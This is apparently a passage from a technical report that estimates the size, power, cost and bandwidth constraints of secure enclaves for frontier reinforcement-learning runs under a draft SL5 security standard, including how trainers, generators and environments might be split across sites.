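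The high estimate assumes that RL now uses as much compute as pre-training, as Epoch AI's 2025 forecast suggested it might. It depends on the duration that Infobae reported, without attribution, for Astra's training, and it exceeds the total calculated above for all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2025. But if Grok 4's RL phase took 123 million H100-hours and RL has since grown fivefold a year, at the same rate as frontier training compute, a run today would take about 920 million (123 million × 5^1.25). Developers also have room to expand. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably still belonged to or served others, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. On 100,000 GB200s, a run of 600 million H100-hours would take 100 days (600 million ÷ 2.5 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 24).

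## How large an enclave a full run would need

The number of chips in an enclave follows from the run's GPU-hours and its deadline:

chips = GPU-hours ÷ (days × 24 × availability)

Availability is the share of the schedule that a chip actually spends on the run, instead of waiting for a repair or standing by as a spare. Published GPU-hours already include the time that chips sit idle while slow rollouts finish, so the formula needs no separate figure for utilisation. The power supply follows from the number of chips:

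power = chips × power per chip at the site

### Power per chip

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 uses an average of 1.28 kilowatts per H100, but the substation and cooling plant have to handle the peak. Without the allowance for chips running below their maximum, the estimate's other factors give about 1.7 kilowatts per H100 (0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2).

A second method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sizing data centres starts from the power of a whole server and adds 14% for other computing equipment. For an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, this comes to 1.45 kilowatts per chip (10.2 ÷ 8 × 1.14). Epoch AI then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for everyone else, to cover cooling and losses, which gives 1.7 or 2.0 kilowatts per chip.

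Colossus seems to use less than 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put its power at about 300 megawatts in September 2025, when it held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. That is about 1.3 kilowatts for each of the 230,000 chips. At 1.7 kilowatts for each older chip and 1.87 for each GB200, which is SemiAnalysis's all-in figure, Colossus would need about 400 megawatts, a third more than reported. The 300 megawatts may leave out cooling, or xAI may have counted on its chips never all peaking at once. In either case, 1.7 kilowatts is a cautious figure for planning, and a site built like Colossus might manage with a quarter less.

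### Chips and megawatts

DeepSeek's RL runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Doing that much work in 10 days would take 625 chips (150,000 GPU-hours ÷ 240 hours) and about 1 megawatt (625 × 1.7 kilowatts). A laboratory could fit those chips into one large room of an existing building.

Frontier runs are much larger. The table applies the two formulas to the low, middle and high estimates for October 2026, and to Grok 4, assuming RL took half of its GPU-hours. All the figures are calculated and assume full availability.

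| Run | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10 million H100-hours | 14,000 chips, 24 MW | 4,600 chips, 8 MW | 2,300 chips, 4 MW |
| Middle, 100 million | 139,000 chips, 237 MW | 46,000 chips, 79 MW | 23,000 chips, 39 MW |
| Grok 4, 123 million | 171,000 chips, 291 MW | 57,000 chips, 97 MW | 28,000 chips, 49 MW |
| High, 600 million | 833,000 chips, 1,421 MW | 278,000 chips, 474 MW | 139,000 chips, 237 MW |
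| Grok 4's work on GB200s | 68,000 chips, 128 MW | 23,000 chips, 43 MW | 11,000 chips, 21 MW |
| High estimate on GB200s | 333,000 chips, 623 MW | 111,000 chips, 208 MW | 56,000 chips, 104 MW |

The length of the run affects the enclave's size almost as much as the choice between neighbouring estimates does. Stretching Grok 4's run from 30 days to 180 shrinks the enclave from 291 megawatts to 49. But xAI released Grok 4 only 142 days after Grok 3, so a 180-day RL phase would have lasted longer than the time between the two releases. The largest runs may be impossible to finish in 30 days, because slow rollouts limit how much extra chips can shorten a run.

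Newer chips considerably reduce the size of the enclave. The GB200 does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic, which SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* confirms, and draws only slightly more power per chip, so the same work takes less than half the megawatts. The power figure is less certain than the speed. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, supports the power figure, since it has roughly 200 megawatts of cooling for about 110,000 GB200s, or 1.8 kilowatts each. But Epoch AI's factors give at least 2.5 kilowatts per chip (1.2 × 1.74 × 1.2), which would raise the 128 megawatts in the table to 171.

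The saving could be larger still, because the GB200 outperforms the H100 by more in generating text than in arithmetic. In a SemiAnalysis benchmark that runs DeepSeek-R1 at 54 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.082 on GB200s and $0.59 on H100s. A GB200 costs $1.86 an hour and an H100 $1.17, so each GB200 processes about 11 times as many tokens an hour as an H100. If rollouts gained as much, and generation took four-fifths of the GPU-hours, Grok 4's work would fit on 26,000 GB200s (171,000 × (0.8 ÷ 11.4 + 0.2 ÷ 2.5)) for 30 days, drawing 48 megawatts.

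That is probably too optimistic. The gap in the benchmark widens as text is generated faster for each user, which suggests that it narrows when a chip generates many rollouts at once, each slowly, as RL systems often do. The high estimate would not shrink in any case, because it was based on GB200 hours.

Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, should help further. SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* describes clear leads over the GB200 in some areas and smaller ones in others.

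### Spare capacity and parallel runs

No site achieves full availability. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the GB200's unreliability and the downtime caused by its backplane, which connects the chips in a rack. An enclave would probably lose more time to each fault than an ordinary data centre, because technicians could not enter freely to replace parts.

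A developer would also want room for more than one job, whether to repeat a failed run or to train several models at once.

Together, these allowances can raise the enclave's size to more than two and a half times the figure in the table. Doing Grok 4's work in 90 days takes 57,000 H100s at full availability and 63,000 at 90%. If monitoring of the kind OpenAI now uses added 15%, the run would need about 73,000. A second run of the same size would double that to 146,000 chips and 248 megawatts. On GB200s, the same enclave would need about 109 megawatts.

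The servers that run the environments are in addition to this. They hold no weights, but the *SL5 Standard* would still require a protected building for them if they had a network connection to the enclave.

### Comparison with existing AI data centres

Colossus was the largest AI data centre in the world when it opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. By November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked had an average of 159 megawatts for computing equipment alone (15.7 gigawatts ÷ 99), more than the roughly 145 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need.

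Colossus 2 was then the largest, with computing power equal to 1.475 million H100s. Running Grok 4's RL in 30 days would take 12% of it. A run at the high estimate would take 56% over the same period, and only one other site on the list, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, could finish that run in a month.

These capacities are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of computing equipment on 6 November, while the organisation's main data page listed 1,246. In the ranking, Epoch AI states that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also notes that operators often divide a site among many jobs and users, so a developer may not be able to use a whole campus for one run.

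Several companies have already built sites large enough for a full RL run, but Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of the site

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1 as of March 2026) puts all equipment with a network path to protected weights or secrets inside a "Red Zone". Builders would follow an applicable part of ICD 705, the directive US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle especially sensitive classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Ducts, pipes and cables must not leave gaps where they pass through it.

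Shielding keeps radio signals from escaping, and power conditioning stops an eavesdropper from inferring the machines' activity from the power line. The rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the zone counts as open storage and within 15 if it counts as closed. A hall full of running servers would presumably count as open.

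The Weight Enclaves sit inside the Red Zone, and each must occupy a single physical facility with no direct network link to any other enclave. A run whose chips constantly exchange weights therefore needs all its chips at one site. The draft does not define a facility precisely, but it mentions encrypted connections between buildings, which suggests that several buildings on one campus might count as one facility.

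Inside the enclave, every rack that processes protected models needs its own shielded enclosure in addition to the shielding around the building. The specification requires a 100-decibel reduction from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of 10 billion. A rack of 72 GB200s needs roughly 135 kilowatts (72 × 1.87), which makes shielding awkward because heavy cables and coolant pipes have to pass through the metal without weakening the shield. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

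The chips need protection against someone who controls the server or has physical access to it. They must block the server's main processor from reading their memory, encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and resist tampering. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, relies on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial security designs generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chip companies have to add the missing features before manufacturing a design, and developing them takes years.

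Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs a continuous escort and has their actions logged. Keeping one pair on site around the clock takes at least nine full-time staff (2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 = 8.4), before counting holidays or escort duty. The company would repeat staff background checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can counter the threat and think developers may need the government's help.

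The draft also prohibits interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. In an ordinary RL run, an engineer who notices a fault can change the code within minutes. A slower process would leave thousands of chips idle or running a job that has gone wrong, which lowers availability in the sizing formula.

### Which demands grow with the enclave

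Some of these requirements cost about the same for a small enclave as for a large one, but many of the hardest cost more as the amount of hardware grows. The right-hand column below is an inference from the draft's wording.

| Requirement | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Shielded enclosures with sealed openings for power and coolant | Racks |
| Tamper protection and encrypted links between chips | Chips |
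| Testing and inspection before use | Chips, although the draft allows sampling for some tests |
| Escorted repairs | Number of faults, and so the number of chips |
| Radio shielding around the building | Floor area |
| Power conditioning | Megawatts |
| Controlled entrances, vetting programme, code signing | Mostly fixed |

An enclave for R1's 625 chips would need about 20 racks, with four H100 servers in each. Doing Grok 4's work in 30 days would take about 950 racks of GB200s (68,000 chips at 72 to a rack), and the high estimate would take about 4,600. If one rack in ten needed a repair visit each month, the smallest enclave would have two visits a month, the second about three a day and the largest about 15 a day. At 15 visits a day, outsiders and escorts would be in the building almost continuously, which would give an attacker many more chances to bribe a technician or plant a device.

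The shielding of a larger enclave also has more joints and openings, any of which can leak. An enclave of several hundred megawatts could therefore be harder to defend than a 1-megawatt room, even if both complied with the same rules.

### Cost

Few public cost figures exist for a site at this level. Nevo estimates tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres but doesn't give their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary AI data centres cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that price, before any extra security, the 291-megawatt enclave would cost $8.7 billion, the 128-megawatt GB200 version would cost $3.8 billion, and an enclave for R1's work would cost about $32 million.

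At the ordinary price of $30 billion per gigawatt, Nevo's $20 billion would pay for about 670 megawatts, so Nevo is probably assuming facilities larger than Grok 4's RL would need, a substantial premium for security, or both.

In Epoch AI's breakdown, servers and networks account for $26 billion of every $38 billion spent, and the building, land and utilities account for the other $12 billion. If shielding and other construction rules doubled that $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third (12 ÷ 38). That increase excludes guards, vetting, shielded racks and any higher price for better-protected chips, none of which has a published estimate.

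### Growth during construction

A developer has to size an enclave for the model it will be training when the building opens. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI (2025) found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. xAI has been the fastest builder, completing Colossus in 122 days. It also installed 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 within six months of buying the warehouse. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months for the same amount of work, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

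In its timelines, Epoch AI allows 150 days after a building gets its roof for the interior work, racks and network. A secure site would presumably take longer, because builders would also have to shield the hall, seal each opening and inspect the hardware.

The power of the leading AI clusters roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If RL runs keep growing at that pace, Grok 4's 291 megawatts would become about 1.2 gigawatts in two years (291 × 4). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has grown faster since mid-2024, doubling every 10 months. At that rate, 291 megawatts would become about 1.5 gigawatts in two years.

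Sites under construction suggest slower growth. The largest that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. At this rate, 291 megawatts would grow to about 650 in two years. However, Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has begun, and xAI has shown that a company can start much later and still finish first.

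All three projections assume that the power an RL run needs grows at the same rate as the power of the largest sites. The power needed could grow more slowly if developers found more efficient methods, or faster if they gave RL a larger share of their chips.

An enclave that turns out too small makes each run longer. If the power a run needs grows fourfold in two years, a 291-megawatt enclave with up-to-date chips would take 120 days for a run that should take 30. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of nearly elevenfold over two years. If the computing a run needs grew that fast, an enclave that kept its original chips would take more than 320 days. Replacing the chips would avoid most of that delay, but the developer would have to inspect a new delivery and bring it in under escort every year or two.

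Most large data centres open in stages. A developer could plan an enclave the same way, reserving land and a grid connection for later halls and building them as its runs grew. Any hall that joined the same Weight Enclave would need the same construction and protected cabling.

### Securing part of an existing campus

A laboratory could secure a site that already holds its chips instead of building a new one, and it might not need the whole campus. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene has a total power capacity of 147 megawatts. At 1.87 to 2.9 kilowatts per GB200, one building could power 50,000 to 79,000 chips, which would finish Grok 4's RL in 26 to 41 days.

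Abilene also suits the plan because Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its only user, whereas three companies share Colossus 2. The *SL5 Standard* allows unprotected areas in the same facility as a Red Zone if no network connects them, so ordinary work could continue in the other buildings. However, Thiergart and colleagues list shared power, cooling and fire suppression among their open questions.

A laboratory could add some protections to a finished building fairly quickly, such as cutting the outside network connections, posting guards, installing controlled entrances and limiting who goes in. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved many of its RL workloads into a more restrictive computing environment within weeks, although it said the cost and delays were great.

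Thiergart and colleagues write that the capabilities in their draft "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They give no examples of failed or slow conversions, and the claim is more convincing for some requirements than for others.

Radio shielding is a good reason to build security in from the start. An ordinary commercial building is unlikely to have enough, since *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls outside classified sites. Adding a continuous barrier around a hall full of working servers would mean sealing every existing pipe and cable, probably with much of the hall shut down. The developer could fit shielded racks in batches, but each batch would take chips out of use. Still, under the draft, builders should include emission controls from the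 start only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves some room for adding them later.

The chips already installed at Abilene lack features that the draft requires, and nobody can add those features to finished chips. A new building would not solve this problem, because a developer that opened an enclave today would have to fill it with similar chips. A new site would still have a supply-chain advantage, since the developer could inspect its hardware before installation. At an existing site, an attacker may have tampered with equipment or recruited staff before the developer decided to secure it.

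An existing campus is also easy to find. Epoch AI locates large sites and estimates their power from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and says sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. A state's intelligence service has better tools than a research institute, but a new enclave of 21 or 49 megawatts would still attract less attention than a campus listed in a public database.

Other experts treat conversion as an open question. Nevo proposes a federal study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be upgraded. The technical rules are also unsettled. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had only just released the first public draft of its own guidance that August.

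The *SL5 Standard* aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for laboratories to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That would work for a building prepared in advance. A developer could start by including the shielding and sealed openings in one building of a planned campus, and use it as an ordinary data centre until it needed an enclave. For a building the size of those at Abilene, doubling the construction cost would add about $1.4 billion to an ordinary price of $4.4 billion (147 megawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt, of which 12/38 is construction).

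## Whether the run can be split between an enclave and other sites

Doing Grok 4's RL in 30 days with every chip inside the enclave would take about 68,000 GB200s and 128 megawatts. If the generators, roughly four-fifths of those chips, could stay in ordinary data centres, the enclave would hold only the trainers, about 14,000 chips drawing 26 megawatts. A developer might also split the chips among several smaller enclaves, or keep them all in one enclave and move only the environments out.

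### Trainers inside, generators outside

Moving the generators out of the enclave would save the most space, but it would not protect the model. The generators hold full copies of the weights, so a thief could steal the weights from one of the other sites.

Cursor split the training of its coding model, Composer 2, in this way. The model has 1.04 trillion weights, and its main training job used GPUs in three regions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor ran the trainers and hired Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, to operate the generators in the United States and Europe. After every update, the trainers uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage. Each generator cluster then downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights, with no direct connection to the trainers. Fireworks AI says the generators shared a pool of GPUs with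 production traffic. This used the hardware efficiently, but it would not suit a developer trying to keep its weights secret, because there were full copies in both the United States and Europe.

The stream of updates also needs protection, because anyone who has the starting checkpoint and records every update can rebuild each later version exactly. Under partial isolation, the starting checkpoint is the pre-trained model, which stays outside the enclave with weaker security.

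Giving the outside generators a less precise or less capable copy of the model doesn't solve the problem. Developers often run generators on weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, but a rounded copy is still a working model. A less capable model would produce rollouts unlike those of the model in training. This is the problem stale weights cause, but worse. Chips that hide the weights from whoever controls the building could in principle make outside generators safe, but current products fall short.

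### How reinforcement learning spread across data centres

Until recently, few developers would have considered running generators far from their trainers, because every update meant sending the whole model. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 87.5 minutes to copy a trillion-weight checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions. In 2026, developers widely adopted the shortcut of sending only the values that changed.

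Rounding leaves most weights unchanged after an update. Generators commonly store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight usually disappears when the trainer rounds the result. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) works through typical numbers. The median weight is about 0.019, so a change has to reach roughly 0.00007 (0.019 ÷ 256) to show up, but one update at a common RL learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, a twenty-fifth of that. The trainers keep a more precise copy of the weights in which these small changes add up, and occasionally a weight reaches the next BF16 value.

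In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one update to the next in models of up to 7 billion weights, although about 99% of weights received a calculated adjustment. In *RL over Commodity Networks*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1.85% of values changed in a 72-billion-weight model and 2.56% in an 8-billion-weight model. Jiang and colleagues measured changes in 0.6% to 1.2% of values over the first five updates of six models, and in about 2% slightly later in two of them.

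These results depend on small learning rates and on Adam, the usual optimiser. In his AI Engineer conference talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Nan Jiang (2026) left open whether updates stay sparse under Muon, a newer optimiser. He said that Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and DeepSeek have adopted Muon.

The table lists some published update sizes. slime's *Delta Weight Sync* documents an open-source training system, and Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* describes the method behind Composer 2. Jiang and colleagues fixed the share of changed values at 3% as a stress test.

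| Source | Weights in the model | Values changed | Size of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 1% | 0.14 GB |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 3% | 5.9 GB |
| Jiang and colleagues | 235 billion | 3% | 11.4 GB |
| slime | 355 billion | about 3% | about 5 GB |
| Fireworks AI | about 1 trillion | under 2% | 22 GB |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | – | "a handful of gigabytes" |

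slime's 5 GB looks low. Three per cent of 355 billion values is almost 11 billion values, which take up 11 GB at one byte each, before counting the data that records where they belong. Scaling up the 235-billion-weight result gives 17 GB (11.4 × 355 ÷ 235). An update of 5 GB would fit a model in which about 1% of values changed. Cursor's figure is hard to check because, as *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) points out, the company has not fully disclosed its encoding.

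The method works over ordinary connections even at the larger sizes. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion weights with generators in up to four regions, and came within 9% of the speed of a single data centre with fast internal links. At a trillion weights, Jiang and colleagues cut the 87.5-minute transfer to between 2.5 and 5 minutes. Companies now sell this as a service. In *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*, Baseten advertises updates to GLM-5.3 that reach clusters around the world in under 40 seconds.

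### The cap on outgoing data

An enclave built to the *SL5 Standard* could not send updates anywhere near this rate, because its hardware limits outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues treat the limit as a last line of defence, since it still works if every other control fails and nobody notices the theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) set out the idea. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include such limits.

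The draft leaves the figure to each developer, who should choose a limit that makes stealing the model infeasible "within acceptable time scales". Suppose a developer wants the theft of a 355-billion-weight model to take a year. At one byte per weight, the model is 355 GB, so the limit is about 11 kilobytes a second (355 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds).

At that rate, a single 5 GB update would take five days to leave the enclave. Sending one every five minutes would require 17 megabytes a second, about 1,500 times the limit. Even at R1-Zero's slower pace of about 18 minutes a round, sending one update per round would require 410 times the limit. Over 4,000 updates, the enclave would send out 20 terabytes, or 56 times the size of the model.

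Better compression makes the updates smaller, but they still exceed a one-year limit. Nan Jiang described shrinking a 500 GB transfer to about 500 MB, a thousandth of the model. Sent every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, updates of that size would be about 105 times the limit. The smallest updates come from LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reports compressing each update to 1.3 MB for a model with 1.7 billion weights, with a slight loss of accuracy. Sent every five minutes, these updates would still be about 40 times a one-year limit for a model of that size in BF16 (1.3 MB ÷ 300 seconds, against 3.4 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds).

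A limit based on the size of the full model may also be too loose for a partial-isolation plan, because a thief who already has the pre-trained model needs only the difference between it and the finished one. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which RL changed 5% to 30% of a model's weights in total. At the one-year limit, a thief could extract the changed values in 18 to 110 days (5% and 30% of 365), plus some time for their positions. Lossy compression could shorten this further if an approximate copy were enough. A long frontier run may change more of the weights than those runs did, but a developer who leaves the base model outside the enclave should still base the limit on the size of the difference.

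### Several enclaves

If every site that holds weights must be an enclave, a developer could still build several small ones. This would not reduce the total number of chips, and each site would need its own guards, controlled entrances and shielding. But three 43-megawatt sites might be easier to power and harder for an adversary to spot than one 128-megawatt site.

The draft bars direct network links between Weight Enclaves, so anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as guarded drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and list it among their main open questions. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. If they decided that someone could, the sparse-update methods would make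 a multi-site run straightforward.

Neighbouring buildings that count as one facility are easier to connect. However, the draft requires all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if encrypted, to travel through a protected distribution system, which is cabling built to deter and detect tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues offer one example of a run split across separate sites, which they call speculative. The sites carry out distributed RL training and synchronise their gradients once a day by physical media. An ordinary drive holds a 355 GB model, so a courier can easily carry enough data, but the wait between deliveries is the difficulty.

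### What daily deliveries do to staleness

The effect depends on whether each enclave has its own trainers. The hypothetical 30-day run from earlier in the report makes 4,000 updates, or about 133 a day. If one enclave trains and the others only generate, the generators' weights are about 133 updates old by the time a new drive arrives, far beyond the 8 that Khatri and colleagues allowed or the 16 that Chen and colleagues allowed. Miahi and Belilovsky refreshed rollouts only every 32 updates in one test to check whether the updates stayed sparse. They did, but the test was not meant to find how stale the weights can get before the model gets worse.

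To stay within the limit of 8, the developer could make only one update every three hours. At that pace, 4,000 updates would take 500 days. A 30-day run would allow only 240 updates, so each batch would have to be about 17 times as large (4,000 ÷ 240). Nobody has published evidence that batches can grow that much without wasting compute.

Some large runs are already slow enough for daily deliveries to be conceivable. Jiang and colleagues cite a measurement for Kimi K2 in which generating one batch of rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a training step. A full step therefore took 3.9 hours, which allows about six a day. If each step makes a single update, that is within the tolerance of 8. But if the drives spend six hours on the road each way, the oldest rollouts are 36 hours behind when they reach the trainers, or about nine steps, which exceeds the tolerance. A faster method in the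 same comparison cut the rollout time by a third, which would put more steps between deliveries.

Giving each enclave its own trainers and generators is closer to what Thiergart and colleagues describe. The generators get fresh weights from trainers in the same building, so staleness stays low. Each enclave trains its own copy of the model, and the developer merges the changes at intervals. This resembles DiLoCo, a pre-training method in which separate groups of chips make many updates independently before combining their results.

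Miahi and Belilovsky tried this with RL and believe they were the first to demonstrate it for language models. Their trainers worked separately for eight updates and then merged. A version that sent only the changes large enough to matter learned as well as standard DiLoCo on maths problems. For a model with 7 billion weights, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per merge. At the same ratio, each trainer would send about 90 GB for a model with 355 billion weights (1.77 × 355 ÷ 7). Sending that much would take three months at the one-year limit, but it fits easily on a drive.

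At 133 updates a day, merging the copies daily would mean an interval 17 times the one tested, and they may drift too far apart to merge well. At six updates a day, the interval would be within the tested range. Separate enclaves with daily merging might therefore suit a run with a few hundred very large updates. But the evidence comes from small models on short tasks, so a developer would be taking a considerable risk by building several secure sites based on it.

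The drives also add risks of theft and sabotage. Each one carries protected material out of a guarded building, so the developer has to protect the vehicle and the encryption keys, and check every drive for tampering before connecting it at the other site.

### Running the model's code outside

A developer following the *SL5 Standard* has little choice but to run the environments outside the Weight Enclave. The draft requires programs inside it to be tested and signed, but in a coding task the model writes new programs and runs them within seconds, thousands of times an hour across the whole job, so nobody could test and sign them all. For experiments that AI models carry out, Thiergart and colleagues specify confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves but on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside world. RL environments would presumably go in the same place.

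Cursor already ran Composer 2's environments this way, on a separate platform for untrusted code, spread over four regions. Each task had its own virtual machine, and the model's tool calls reached it over the network. The platform can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines in a single cluster and start more than 500 a second.

In a secure version, those servers would have no internet connection. Cursor ran a private copy of its production systems so that the model could use the same tools as in the real product. An SL5 developer would also have to copy everything else a task relies on, such as software packages, documentation and web pages, and screen it for attacks before bringing it in.

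This split barely shrinks the enclave, because every generator and trainer chip stays inside. It keeps untrusted code away from the weights, but it requires a constant flow of text across the boundary.

A fixed, signed program inside the enclave could check the answer to a maths problem without anything having to leave. Agent tasks would require data to leave, and they make up a growing part of frontier training.

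### How much text would leave

Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a token takes about 2 bytes after reasonable compression. A trillion tokens of rollouts would then be 2 terabytes, more than five times the size of the 355 GB model. Thiergart and colleagues base their outgoing limit on the assumption that a model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and state that a developer needs other controls where it isn't. An RL run that sends out its full rollouts breaks that assumption. The one-year limit lets out only 29 GB in 30 days, so sending 2 terabytes in that time would take about 69 times the allowed amount.

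The environments don't need most of this text. A rollout is largely the model's reasoning, which only the trainers use, and they are inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing such "thinking tokens" before a response leaves the enclave. In RL, the generators could send out just the tool calls, which are the commands to run and the files to write. The outgoing limit doesn't apply to the results that come back.

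No published measurement gives the share of rollout tokens that are tool calls. The share probably varies a lot, because a command to run a test takes a few dozen tokens and a new source file may take thousands. The table therefore uses assumed shares of 1% and 10%.

A frontier run would also produce far more than a trillion tokens. The 2-trillion-token run described earlier, on a model with 37 billion active weights, would take between 720,000 and 5 million H100-hours, depending on utilisation. At those rates, the middle estimate of 100 million H100-hours for a 2026 frontier run would produce roughly 40 to 280 trillion tokens. A larger model would produce fewer in the same time. All the figures in the table are calculations that assume 2 bytes per token.

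| Text that leaves the enclave | 1 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 280 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 TB | 80 TB | 560 TB |
| Tool calls, if 10% of tokens | 200 GB | 8 TB | 56 TB |
| Tool calls, if 1% of tokens | 20 GB | 800 GB | 5.6 TB |

If tool calls make up 1% of the tokens in a trillion-token run, sending only those calls would take 20 GB, which fits under the 29 GB that the limit allows in 30 days. If they make up 10%, the run would have to last almost seven months, or the limit would have to be seven times as high. For a frontier run, even a 1% share would be larger than the 355 GB model.

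*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a way to compress the text much further. The developer trains a weak model, whose theft it could tolerate, to imitate the strong one, and keeps a copy on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token, so the enclave only has to send enough information to correct the prediction. If the weak model gave the right token a probability of one half every time, each token would take 1 bit instead of 16. That would cut the 800 GB in the table to 50 GB, which is close to the monthly limit, and the 5.6 terabytes to 350 GB. But the strong model changes throughout an RL run, so the developer would have to keep retraining the weak model and send out each new version as well.

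The draft also suggests that the protected model could send a high-level plan to a weaker model outside the enclave, which would carry it out. This would save a lot of bandwidth in research work, but it doesn't suit RL on coding, because there the protected model is meant to learn to do the detailed work itself.

Two boundaries may be more practical. The developer could put the environment servers in their own guarded zone next to the Weight Enclave, let tool calls flow into it freely, and place the strict limit on what leaves that zone. Almost nothing would need to leave, since the tasks go in beforehand and the results return to the enclave. The draft doesn't describe this arrangement, and a developer would have to justify the higher limit on the inner boundary as one of the "alternative controls" that the draft calls for. The zone would run unreviewed code on machines that could receive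 stolen weights hidden among the tool calls, so it would need the same guards, shielding and vetting as the enclave. The developer would also have to erase or destroy its drives before they left the building.

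## Whether isolating only the last part of the run is enough

If every chip that holds weights has to be inside the enclave, a developer could still make the enclave smaller by moving the run there late. The first nine-tenths would happen in an ordinary data centre and only the last tenth in the enclave. Grok 4's RL would take 68,000 GB200s for 30 days, so 6,800 could do the last tenth in the same time, drawing about 13 megawatts (6,800 × 1.87 kilowatts). The whole run would then last 57 days, with 27 outside the enclave and 30 inside. To finish in 30 days, the developer would need 68,000 chips in the enclave for the last three days, so the enclave would be no smaller than one for the whole run.

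Even the slower version makes sense only if the last tenth of the run adds a lot to the model, because a thief could still take the checkpoint from the nine-tenths mark.

### How the gains spread over a run

Khatri and colleagues found that a model's pass rate during RL follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the attainable gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

The attainable gain is the difference between the starting pass rate and a ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

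They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each problem. For the model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then trained on to 100,000. The later results closely matched the prediction. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. In a joint run on maths and code, the pass rate in each subject followed its own curve of the same kind. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted much less accurately. When fitted to the same range for the smaller model, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate was levelling off near 65%.

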